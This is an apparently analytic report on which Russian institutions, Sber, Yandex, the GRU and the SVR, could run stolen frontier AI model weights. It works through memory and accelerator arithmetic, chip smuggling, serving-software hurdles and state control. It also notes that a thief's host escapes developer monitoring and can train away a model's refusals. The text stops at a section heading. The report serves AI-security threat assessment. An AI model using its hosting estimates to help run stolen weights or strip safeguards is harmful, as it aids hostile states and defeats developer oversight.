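# Russian, Iranian and North Korean institutions that could host stolen frontier AI models

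## What does an organisation need to run a stolen frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them and run them on computers they control. Customers send questions and get answers, but they never receive the model itself. A thief who got a copy would still need somewhere to run it. The host is the organisation that runs the stolen copy on hardware it controls.

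Only a few institutions in Russia, Iran and North Korea look like plausible hosts for a stolen model. The Russian candidates are the military intelligence service (GRU), the foreign intelligence service (SVR), the state laboratories, and two companies that train their own AI models, Sber (the country's largest bank) and Yandex (its largest internet company). The Iranian candidates are the universities and the bodies linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force with its own intelligence, cyber and industrial arms. The North Korean candidate is the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the country's main foreign intelligence and hacking agency. US export controls bar all three countries from buying advanced AI chips openly, so the comparison has to start with hardware. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from known purchases, published models, sanctions notices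 and past operations.

### Why running a model is cheaper than training it

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a developer's computers feed the model text and repeatedly adjust these weights to improve its predictions. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of weights, which they also call parameters. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both training and inference use accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series.

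Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter used. Training on one token takes about six, because the computers must also work out how to change each parameter. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing thirty billion answers of a thousand tokens each (6 × 10 trillion, divided by 2 × 1,000). Training also needs more memory, often around 16 bytes per parameter compared with one or two for inference, because the software stores extra numbers to track how each parameter should change.

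Running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) of how thieves might take a model and how developers could stop them, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for a thousand tokens of inference. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens. These are old figures for old models, and the inference figure is for a large provider that buys chips freely and keeps them busy. A host that pays smugglers' prices for a few servers and leaves them idle at night will pay much more per answer, but still very little compared with the cost of training.

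### The memory sum

An organisation first needs enough accelerators to hold the model's weights. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, and for normal use the whole model must fit in the combined memory of the accelerators that run it.

Sber has published a large model that can serve as an example. Its model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, lists 702 billion parameters. The model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through a small part of the network, so only 36 billion parameters are used for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need a different part. Sber offers a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so its weights take up 702 gigabytes (GB).

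A standard AI server holds eight accelerators. If each has 80 GB of memory, the server's 640 GB is too little for the model. Accelerators with 141 GB each bring the total to 1,128 GB, which fits the weights and leaves 426 GB free. Both kinds of chip are common Nvidia products, so whether one server is enough can depend on which generation a smuggler obtained.

Leading labs do not publish the sizes of their models. RAND's 2024 study reported only an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). We therefore assume that a current frontier model has three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 3,000 GB and require three of the larger servers or five of the smaller ones. The table repeats this calculation for other storage formats and counts only the weights.

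| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Servers of 8 × 80 GB | Servers of 8 × 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 702 billion parameters | 0.5 | 351 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 702 billion parameters | 1 | 702 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 702 billion parameters | 2 | 1,404 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 3 trillion parameters (assumed) | 0.5 | 1,500 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 3 trillion parameters (assumed) | 1 | 3,000 GB | 5 | 3 |
| 3 trillion parameters (assumed) | 2 | 6,000 GB | 10 | 6 |

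A host that is short of chips can compress the model, as in the half-byte rows, by rounding the weights to fewer digits, with some loss of quality. A host with hardly any accelerators can also keep a compressed model in a server's ordinary memory and accept perhaps a few tokens per second, which would be workable for one patient user but too slow for a busy office.

### Fifty analysts or a whole country

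The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the model also needs memory for each open conversation, to store a record of every token so far. Sber's engineers chose a design that compresses this record. We assume it takes 70 kilobytes per token, which is plausible for a model of that type. Older designs can need several times as much.

When an intelligence analyst loads 100,000 tokens of documents, about the length of a long book, they take up 7 GB of memory. Fifty analysts doing this at once need 350 GB. The 426 GB left over on the larger server could hold that if the software spreads the conversations across the chips instead of copying each one to every chip, but in practice less memory is available. The launch example on the *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* card uses sixteen accelerators in two servers and sets aside 70 per cent of their memory for weights and conversations together. With that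 limit, a single server with 141 GB chips has only 88 GB left for conversations, enough for a dozen analysts. Two such servers leave about 877 GB, which is ample for fifty. For the assumed three-trillion-parameter model, five servers would leave about 950 GB.

A small team needs about sixteen to forty modern accelerators. This estimate rests on assumptions about frontier model sizes that nobody outside the labs can check, and it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. Even if it is three times too low, a small installation would still need far fewer accelerators than a national service.

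A national service would need far more hardware. If 100,000 people were waiting for an answer at the same moment and each received 20 tokens a second, the service would have to produce two million tokens a second, compared with a thousand for the fifty analysts. If one server could produce 5,000 tokens a second (again an assumption, and the true figure varies widely with the model and the software), the country would need 400 servers, or 3,200 accelerators, before counting spares. Selling access abroad would be harder still. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI with a public service. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, but the arithmetic here is consistent with its argument.

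However, models now often work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and one analyst can start many of them. If each of the fifty staff ran twenty agents, each with 100,000 tokens, the conversations alone would fill 7,000 GB. Serving them would take about eight copies of the two-server installation, or 128 accelerators. A hacking unit with fifty staff could therefore want several times the hardware its size suggests, though it would get useful work out of much less.

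### What the file leaves out

RAND's 2024 study lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers connect. The plan is small, many employees know it, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the study, added some machine-learning skill in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

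That is probably right for a host with good engineers and ordinary Nvidia servers, but it looks less certain for the institutions covered here. Sber published its GigaChat model for others to use, and the model card lists several free programs that can serve it (including vLLM and SGLang), gives a launch command, and refers readers to guides for models of similar scale. A stolen frontier model would come with none of this unless the thief also took the developer's serving code. The host's engineers would have to write support for an unfamiliar design, then check that the answers were as good as the original's, because a small set-up error can leave a model that writes fluently but reasons badly.

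A host would also need software that lets the model search files, run programs or attack a network. A model on its own only turns text into text, so this software passes its commands to other systems and returns the results. It doesn't come with the weights, and the GigaChat card lists it as a separate layer. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes a suspected state-sponsored campaign in 2025 that used such software to carry out attacks autonomously, and finds that free, downloadable frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of what that software did. Connecting a model to an agency's own archives takes longer, because the connection has to be built for that agency.

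Serving programs contain routines tuned to particular hardware, and a host using chips other than Nvidia's, such as Huawei's or a mixture of whatever its intermediaries could buy, may have to rewrite some of them. Some accelerators also cannot calculate in the one-byte format that the 702 GB figure assumes. The engineers could convert the weights to another compact format and test how much quality they had lost, or they could store two bytes per parameter and double the memory. The number of people in each country who can do this work is a better guide to a host's prospects than the size of its hacking force.

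Finally, the file does not contain the training recipe, meaning the methods, data and experiments that produced the weights. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, weights give their holder a capability that it can use at once and fine-tune (adjust with a little further training). A recipe lets its holder build new models, but only with the computing power, data and engineers to follow it. A host with only stolen weights would therefore have one model, which would become outdated as the original developer built newer ones. According to the study, the holder can use the weights without further research, which seems too strong for a host on improvised hardware. But even if the host needed weeks or months of engineering, the comparison would not change much. For a country with few accelerators, the weights are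 clearly more useful to steal than the recipe.

### The thief need not be the host

Most published work on model theft concerns the thief. RAND's 2024 study sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale. OC1 is roughly one person with some security skills, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, and includes criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. OC4 is a hundred people with a year and $10 million, backed by a state that can intercept communications and give its agents legal cover. OC5 is a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion, and RAND reserves it for the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

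The five security levels match the five classes, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The ratings are second-hand and come from unnamed people, but Faisal also notes that Anthropic said in its own risk report of August 2026 that its safeguards did not cover state attackers who use chains of unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

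The classes do not name countries, but past operations suggest which class some countries belong in. Nevo recounts the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by the SVR. The group hid a back door in a routine software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention. Nobody noticed for about 14 months. That looks like at least OC4 work. For North Korea, the 2024 study cites an allegation that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, though a budget is weaker evidence of skill than a successful attack.

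Breaking into a lab takes patience, people and knowledge of software flaws, while hosting a model takes chips, electricity and machine-learning engineers, so an institution can be excellent at one and bad at the other. Different institutions can also do the two jobs, because a stolen model is easy to transfer. A 3,000 GB file takes under seven hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit line. An intelligence service could steal a model and pass it to a bank, a criminal could sell one to a government, or one government could give a copy to another. A model can also leak without a thief to trace, and anyone with the hardware can then host it. The 2024 study counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

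RAND's scale is therefore of little use for ranking hosts, so this report uses three other tests. Capacity covers the accelerators an institution controls, whether it can link enough of them together, and whether it has the staff to run an unfamiliar model. Motive covers what the institution would do with a frontier model that it could not do with a free one. Safety discipline covers how far a host examines a model for danger, keeps its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse or limit dangerous uses), restricts what it may do, and protects it from loss. Safety discipline matters because the host decides what restraints remain on a stolen model. Nevo points out that the developer's monitoring stops once someone else runs the model, and that further training can remove its refusals.

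### What the public record shows about theft

Reporting up to 5 December 2026 contains no confirmed case of Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing the weights of a frontier model. Several recent incidents sound like such thefts but were not.

The largest group concerns distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September warning by three US agencies that six China-based firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 that also describes the campaigns as principally Chinese. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier must also train a model, so distillation is a poor option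 for anyone who mainly lacks chips.

Other cases involve people using a model they had no right to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a working key to Anthropic's systems. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The people in those cases also used a model on the developer's own computers, so the company could watch them and cut them off, which it could not do to a host with its own copy.

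Nobody has publicly shown that such a theft has happened, but that is weak evidence that none has. National security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intruders also stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, according to RAND's 2024 study. A lab that did discover a theft might keep quiet about it, and so might the government it told.

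## Could Sber or Yandex run one?

Sber could almost certainly run a stolen frontier model for a small team, and Yandex probably could. Both companies serve large models to the public every day, and the 16 to 40 modern accelerators that a small team needs would be a tiny fraction of what either company has. The evidence is stronger for Sber, which publishes its biggest models with instructions for running them. Yandex publishes less, and the last good count of its accelerators dates from before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

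### Sber's own models

On 26 November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, which has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token. The table compares it with the two large models that came before it. The hardware column shows Sber's own example set-up.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Weights at one byte each | Accelerators in Sber's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
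| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 702 billion | 36 billion | 702 GB | 16 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (July 2026) | 432 billion | 28 billion | 432 GB | 8 |
| GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | 708 billion | 41 billion | 708 GB | 16 |

Sber specifies two servers for GigaChat 4, each with eight 80 GB Nvidia H100s (Antipov 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). At two bytes per parameter, the model needs four such servers (Faisal 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). The three-trillion-parameter frontier model assumed earlier would be about four times as large, so its host would have to split it across more servers, but Sber already splits models across servers.

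The GigaChat team's designs show how its skill has grown. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes an open model with only 20 billion parameters, which the team trained from scratch. The team based the design of its 702-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Sber's *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* calls the Sber model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but says the team trained it from scratch on its own text.

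Sber's engineers moved further from the Chinese design with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, whose launch Mitchell (2026) reported on 7 July in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*. In some layers, the model replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, a technique called linear attention. According to Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, this cuts the memory needed per token to about a quarter.

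That saving matters for a host with few chips. On a server of eight 80 GB accelerators, the model card's launch settings reserve 512 GB for weights and conversations, of which the weights leave 80 GB free. If GigaChat 3.1 needs 70 kilobytes per token, as assumed earlier, its successor needs about 17.5. An analyst's 100,000 tokens of documents would take up 1.75 GB, so one server of this older type could hold the documents of about 45 such analysts at once. A stolen model would keep its developer's design, and the thief could not add this saving without a lot of retraining. But the work shows that Sber employs people who understand in detail how a model uses memory.

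The card also includes instructions to download a proposed change to SGLang and another to vLLM, because the standard releases of these serving programs could not yet run the new design. Somebody, presumably at Sber, had to write that support, and the host of a stolen frontier model would probably have to do the same. Sber's engineers had an advantage with GigaChat because they had designed the model and could check the results against their own training software. With a stolen model they would first have to work out the design, so the work would be harder but of a familiar kind.

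Training demands much more of a computing cluster than inference does, and GigaChat 4's size and training data allow a rough estimate of the computing Sber used. Antipov reports that the developers raised the planned training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, 41 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens come to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed in the two-byte format would need some 3.4 million hours, so 1,400 of them would take 100 days. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast, so Sber would have needed roughly 4,500 of those. The one-byte format that Sber used to train GigaChat 3.5 could reduce the H100 figure by up to half. Sber might also have rented computing abroad, which would make this weaker evidence of what it owns. Still, an organisation that can run a training job on a thousand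 or more chips for months can also run inference on forty.

Experts interviewed by Vedomosti estimated the development cost of Sber's new model at 4 billion to 6 billion roubles, roughly $50 million to $80 million (*«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября*, 2026).

In a press release published by ITWeb as *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), Sber ranks GigaChat 4 level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks and ahead of every other model it compared in Russian conversation. GigaChat 4 scores 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software faults. For the older GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Antipov gives a score of 64.7 per cent on the same test, while the model card lists 42.6 per cent. The model card describes a version that answers immediately, and the 64.7 per cent score may come from a slower version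 that reasons first.

GigaChat 4 falls well behind DeepSeek's models on harder tests. Faisal reports that it scored 35.4 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, against 74.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and that Sber left the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, out of its comparison. On difficult academic questions, according to Antipov, it scored 23.9 per cent against 43.4 for DeepSeek 4.1. Sber therefore has a reason to want a better model, but these scores are weak evidence of whether it could run one, because they mostly measure how well Sber trains models, and stolen weights are already trained.

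Sber also has the software that lets a model work as an agent. According to ITWeb, GigaChat 4 can work in the background for several hours and take more than a hundred steps, calling other programs. The company sells a platform for managing such agents, and at the same conference it released a free framework that uses agents' past mistakes to improve them. The ITWeb article is a press release and probably overstates what the product can do, but the product exists, and Sber could connect a different model to it.

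### Yandex starts from other people's weights

Yandex built the main model behind its assistant, Alice, by further training the weights of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model's weights normally start as random numbers, and Yandex says in its documentation, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), that starting from Qwen's weights instead took "an order of magnitude less time."

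Yandex also runs other developers' models without adapting them. Its AI Studio platform rents out models to businesses, and Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* relays figures for the first half of 2026 that Yandex representatives gave the newspaper Kommersant. Yandex's own models handled 54 per cent of the platform's tokens, Qwen 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5 per cent. Other developers' models therefore handled more than two-fifths of the tokens, in addition to Alibaba's contribution to Alice.

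This may be better evidence of an ability to host stolen weights than training a model from scratch would be. A host's engineers have to get a model that others made running correctly on the chips they have, schedule requests from many users so that the chips stay busy, and perhaps train the model further for Russian or a special task. Yandex does this work commercially, for customers who would notice slow service or poor answers.

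Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI want outsiders to use their open-weight models, so they publish the designs, and volunteers and chip makers write fast software for them. A closed frontier model has none of that support. The weights of Qwen3-235B also fit on one server, while the assumed frontier model would need several. The DeepSeek models that Yandex serves may be larger (Sber's comparisons list versions of 284 billion and 685 billion parameters). So Yandex has shown that it can adapt and serve a foreign model at scale, but there is less public evidence that it can write the software needed to run an undocumented one. The reverse is true of Sber, whose engineers got a new design to run for GigaChat 3.5.

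Other Russian companies have the same skills. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank and the mobile operator MTS both built their models on Qwen, and that T-Bank says this saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training from scratch. An intelligence service that needed a few people who knew how to run someone else's model could therefore recruit from several companies.

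Sber appears to have trained its own model, so the Russia Program goes too far in arguing that Russian companies can adjust existing models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch. bne IntelliNews reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and found that all but Sber's GigaChat were built on Qwen. Sber has also published GigaChat 4's base model and snapshots of its weights from partway through training, which would be hard to produce if the model were someone else's.

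### How many accelerators do they have?

Neither company publishes a current count of its GPUs. The best figure for Sber comes from *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025), which quotes an anonymous AI expert close to Sber's team as saying that the bank had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. Dobrynin's employer, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, could not confirm the number, and it is unclear which chips it includes. But it is consistent with the training estimate above, which would require 1,000 to 5,000 GPUs.

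Yandex's last clear disclosure is older, from November 2021, when it had three machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, with about 3,800 A100s between them. Some will have failed since then, and Yandex has presumably bought others. The A100 cannot calculate in the one-byte format. At two bytes per parameter, the assumed frontier model needs eighty A100s with 80 GB of memory each for its weights alone.

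The next table compares these stocks with the installations sketched earlier. It allows ten kilowatts (kW) for each eight-chip server, about the most that an H100 server draws, and excludes cooling.

| Installation | Accelerators | Share of Sber's reported 9,000 | Share of Yandex's 3,800 in 2021 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team, upper estimate | 40 | 0.4% | 1% | 50 kW |
| Fifty staff running 1,000 agents | 128 | 1.4% | 3% | 160 kW |
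| National service | 3,200 | 36% | 84% | 4,000 kW |

The shares treat all chips as equal, which overstates the power of Yandex's A100s. Even if the small team needed five times as many A100s, it would use about 5 per cent of the 2021 stock. To run a national service, Sber would probably have to take chips from GigaChat, and Yandex might not have enough.

### Imports, Chinese chips and electricity

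New hardware has become much harder to get. Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips needed for AI were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data that To Vima republished. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 per cent of the remaining imports, up from about 22 per cent in 2021. Trade statistics miss some smuggling, and they record the country that shipped a chip rather than the company that made it, so many of the chips arriving from Hong Kong may be Nvidia's.

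Grey imports, meaning sanctioned hardware bought through intermediaries in third countries, filled part of the gap for a while. bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta, reports that they fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. These numbers are second-hand and can't be verified, but the trend agrees with other evidence. The Insider, citing the business outlet RBC, reports that Russia imported 35,000 servers in 2024, but that separate figure covers servers of all kinds, most of which were probably ordinary machines without accelerators.

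Dozens of servers a year is far too few for a company that wants to train the next GigaChat, but plenty for hosting a stolen model. Three dozen eight-chip servers would hold 288 accelerators, enough for seven small teams at the upper estimate. At an assumed smuggler's price of $600,000 per server, the hardware for one team would cost $3 million. bne IntelliNews puts the combined 2026 AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

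Either recent Nvidia chips have reached Russia, at least in small numbers, or sellers expect them to. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a server that the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers announced in December 2025. It takes up to twenty of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, which US rules bar from export to Russia. Twenty H200s have 2,820 GB of memory, slightly too little for the assumed frontier model at one byte per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fit with more than 1,300 GB to spare. The server's data sheet shows only what the machine can accept, not how many customers have chips to put in it.

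Smuggled hardware has other drawbacks. Dobrynin writes that Nvidia will not honour the warranty on a smuggled chip, so a host needs spares. bne IntelliNews adds that Nvidia can now tell from network delays which country a chip is in and can block those in Russia. Even if that is true, a careful host would keep a stolen model on an isolated network, where a check that relies on timing messages to outside servers should not work.

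Sber would prefer to buy Chinese chips. During President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the bank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run GigaChat on them, as Bryanski reported for Reuters. Gref did not name a supplier. The most likely chips are Huawei's Ascend 950 series, and Sber would have to wait behind ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to get them. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth, and that Huawei was aiming to make 750,000 of the main version in 2026 despite poor factory yields.

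An order for forty chips would be tiny compared with those volumes, and if Huawei would not sell directly, a reseller might. Eight chips of the series' training version, with 144 GB each, would have more memory than eight H200s. Tom's Hardware reports that Sber already uses a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian hardware, so its engineers should have some practice moving models between types of chip. VTB, another large Russian bank, has been switching to Chinese GPUs since March 2026, according to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*.

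Russian-made chips will not help soon. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9 per cent of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element mostly makes parts for defence and industry. bne IntelliNews expects the first AI accelerators from the Russian designer Baikal around 2029 or 2030.

Electricity is an obstacle to large data centres. bne IntelliNews reports that utilities in the Moscow region, where most of Russia's AI developers are based, refuse to connect new ones. It puts the capacity of all Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, compared with 1.3 gigawatts already operating at a single xAI site near Memphis. The Russia Program gives a higher estimate of 2.6 gigawatts for April 2024, though the two may be counting different things. It also reports that in late 2024 Sber and T-Bank were struggling to find sites in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the search for land for a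 60-megawatt centre can take three years.

None of this would stop a small host. Forty accelerators draw about 50 kW, less than a thousandth of what a 60-megawatt centre uses, and an existing server room could often supply that. A company that already runs data centres would not need a new power connection even for the thousand-agent installation.

### Why "not a contender" is a different claim

Many observers have dismissed Russia as a competitor in AI, and they are mostly right. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames the country's institutions, arguing that weak property rights, courts that do not protect businesses and the concentration of power in a small circle discourage the people who might build a Russian OpenAI. Kiselev recalls that at a 2016 conference the historian Loren Graham told his Russian hosts, "You want the milk without the cow."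 Graham said Russia had often invented things but had failed to build the economy that turns inventions into products.

If Russia stole a model's weights, it would not need the institutions that Kiselev finds missing to create the model, because the developer would already have paid for the research and training. KCSI, a centre for the study of intelligence at King's College London, makes the similar point about Russian intelligence that once someone else has trained a model, it can run on far less sophisticated hardware. Kiselev also dismisses GigaChat as a niche product for the home market, especially the state sector. That is a fair commercial criticism, but a supplier that already provides AI to Russian state bodies is well placed to host a model for one of them.

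The loss of skilled people is a more serious objection, because a host needs engineers too. The Russian government itself says that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, left the country in 2022. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russian technology and now runs a company in Prague, gave the Journal her own estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the most talented AI workers had gone. Dobrynin reports that one of the developers of Kandinsky, Sber's image generator, joked that nearly all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented flat in Yerevan.

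Sber released its 702-billion-parameter models, GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4, after that exodus. A frontier lab needs hundreds of excellent researchers, but getting a stolen model to run might take a dozen good engineers a few months (a guess that fits the size of the job). Sber clearly still has those engineers. Yandex probably does too, though it lost people to emigration and again when its parent company split.

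The pessimists' evidence matters more over time. A stolen model will be out of date within a year or so, and a host that cannot replace its chips will fall behind as frontier models grow, so Russia could run a model stolen in 2026 but struggle to run one stolen in 2029.

### Who owns them, and what can the state demand?

The Russian state controls Sber through the National Wealth Fund, a government reserve that, according to Faisal, holds 50 per cent plus one of the bank's voting shares. Putin also gives the bank orders directly, and around the start of 2025 he instructed it and the government to work with China on AI.

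Yandex is a private company, but it has lost the foreign ownership that once gave it some independence from the Kremlin. Its parent was a Dutch company with many Western shareholders until July 2024, when the parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors that included Yandex managers and a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. The Dutch company kept some foreign businesses and renamed itself Nebius. Nebius now supplies AI computing to Microsoft. Kiselev doubts that any company based in Russia could win such a contract, since global firms do not want Russian agencies to see their data.

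Several laws give the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, access to both companies. The 1995 law on the FSB allows it to place serving officers in any organisation, state or private, if the management agrees. Amendments passed in 2016 require online services to store their users' messages and give the FSB what it needs to decode them. In 2019 the FSB used these rules to press Yandex for the encryption keys to its email and file storage. Since September 2023 taxi services, including Yandex's, have had to give the FSB round-the-clock access to their trip records.

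These powers mainly cover data and people, and do not clearly oblige a company to run a particular model in secret. They also belong to the FSB, while the GRU and the SVR are more likely to steal a foreign model. A law of July 2022 comes closer to creating such an obligation. It allows the government to adopt special economic measures in support of military operations abroad, and companies may not refuse defence contracts while these measures are in force. The defence ministry, which includes the GRU, could presumably define hosting a model as a service under such a contract.

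In practice the state would rarely need to cite a law. In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, complained that Yandex's assistant, Alice, had refused to answer a question about monuments to a Ukrainian nationalist. According to Dobrynin, Medvedev called the assistant's creator a coward and hinted that Yandex's managers might deserve to be labelled "foreign agents", a status the authorities use against dissenters. If an unanswered question can lead to that sort of threat, refusing to help military intelligence would be very risky.

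Yandex also depends on the state to reach its customers. *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (Zavadskaya, 2026) describes how the authorities moved in 2025 and 2026 from blocking individual websites to controlling access to whole networks. Sber and Yandex both benefit from official favour. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the software company InfoWatch, complained that Russia's 2026 AI law would cement their joint monopoly.

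Neither company could probably refuse a firm request from the Kremlin, but it is less clear whether anyone would make one. An intelligence service might not want a stolen model in a company with thousands of technical staff, some of whom will eventually move to Yerevan or Dubai. Work on state secrets also requires an FSB licence and cleared employees, so the company would have to set up a closed unit. The service might prefer to borrow a few servers and engineers and keep the model on its own premises.

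### What would exposure cost them?

Sber has less to lose in the West because it is already under US blocking sanctions, which freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Washington could add little to that directly, but it could frighten Sber's remaining suppliers. According to The Russia Program, Chinese chip factories have declined to make Russian processors for fear of secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned one. If the US proved that Sber was running a stolen American model, Huawei's resellers might decide the bank's business was not worth the risk. Sber could also lose its page on Hugging Face, the US-based site where it publishes GigaChat, and its offers to build models for friendly governments would become awkward.

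Yandex has more to lose than Sber. As of 2025 it was not under US blocking sanctions, and its Yango brand runs taxi and delivery services in the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere that depend on foreign banks, app stores and regulators. If it were caught running a stolen model, the whole group could be sanctioned. Its managers would have good reason to avoid one if the choice were theirs. They could keep using Chinese open-weight models, which are legal, free and already in their products.

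The risk of exposure depends heavily on how the model is used. If either company put a stolen model into its public assistant, millions of people could question it, and the original developer could compare its answers, mistakes and way of splitting words into tokens with those of its own model. If the company ran the model on a few servers on a closed network, outsiders could not test it. The developer would then have to learn of the copy from a defector, an intercepted message or its own investigation of the theft. A state-owned bank with 9,000 accelerators would also have little trouble explaining the use of forty.

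## What could Russia's spy services and state laboratories run themselves?

Nobody has publicly shown that the GRU or the SVR owns a modern AI server. The only AI machine that investigators have tied to either service probably ran a model hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. Even so, each service could probably host a stolen model for a small team. This would take sixteen to forty accelerators, which cost a few million dollars, and a Russian manufacturer advertises a machine that holds twenty. Finding engineers to get the model running would be harder than buying the hardware.

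### Three GRU units and the SVR

The GRU has hackers in at least three units. Unit 26165 breaks into computers to steal emails and documents, and security companies call its hackers APT28 or Fancy Bear. RFE/RL reports that British, Dutch and US authorities place it in the GRU's 85th Main Special Service Center, and that the FBI says its hackers hijacked routers around the world to spy on people. Unit 74455, also called Sandworm, attacks infrastructure such as Ukraine's power grid and released the NotPetya malware in 2017. Unit 29155 specialises in sabotage, and Militarnyi's *GRU Hacker Unit Exposed After Journalists Access Unsecured Server* links it to the attempted poisoning of the defector Sergei Skripal and to explosions at ammunition depots in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. It also has hackers, whom journalists identified through an unsecured server.

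The SVR collects political and diplomatic secrets. Its hackers are known as APT29, Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Russian bears in cyberspace* lists EU and US government bodies, non-governmental organisations and the energy sector among their main targets.

Indictments, sanctions notices and leaks have revealed much about these units' officers, targets and malware but almost nothing about their computing, and neither service publishes what it buys.

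### A server in a rented apartment

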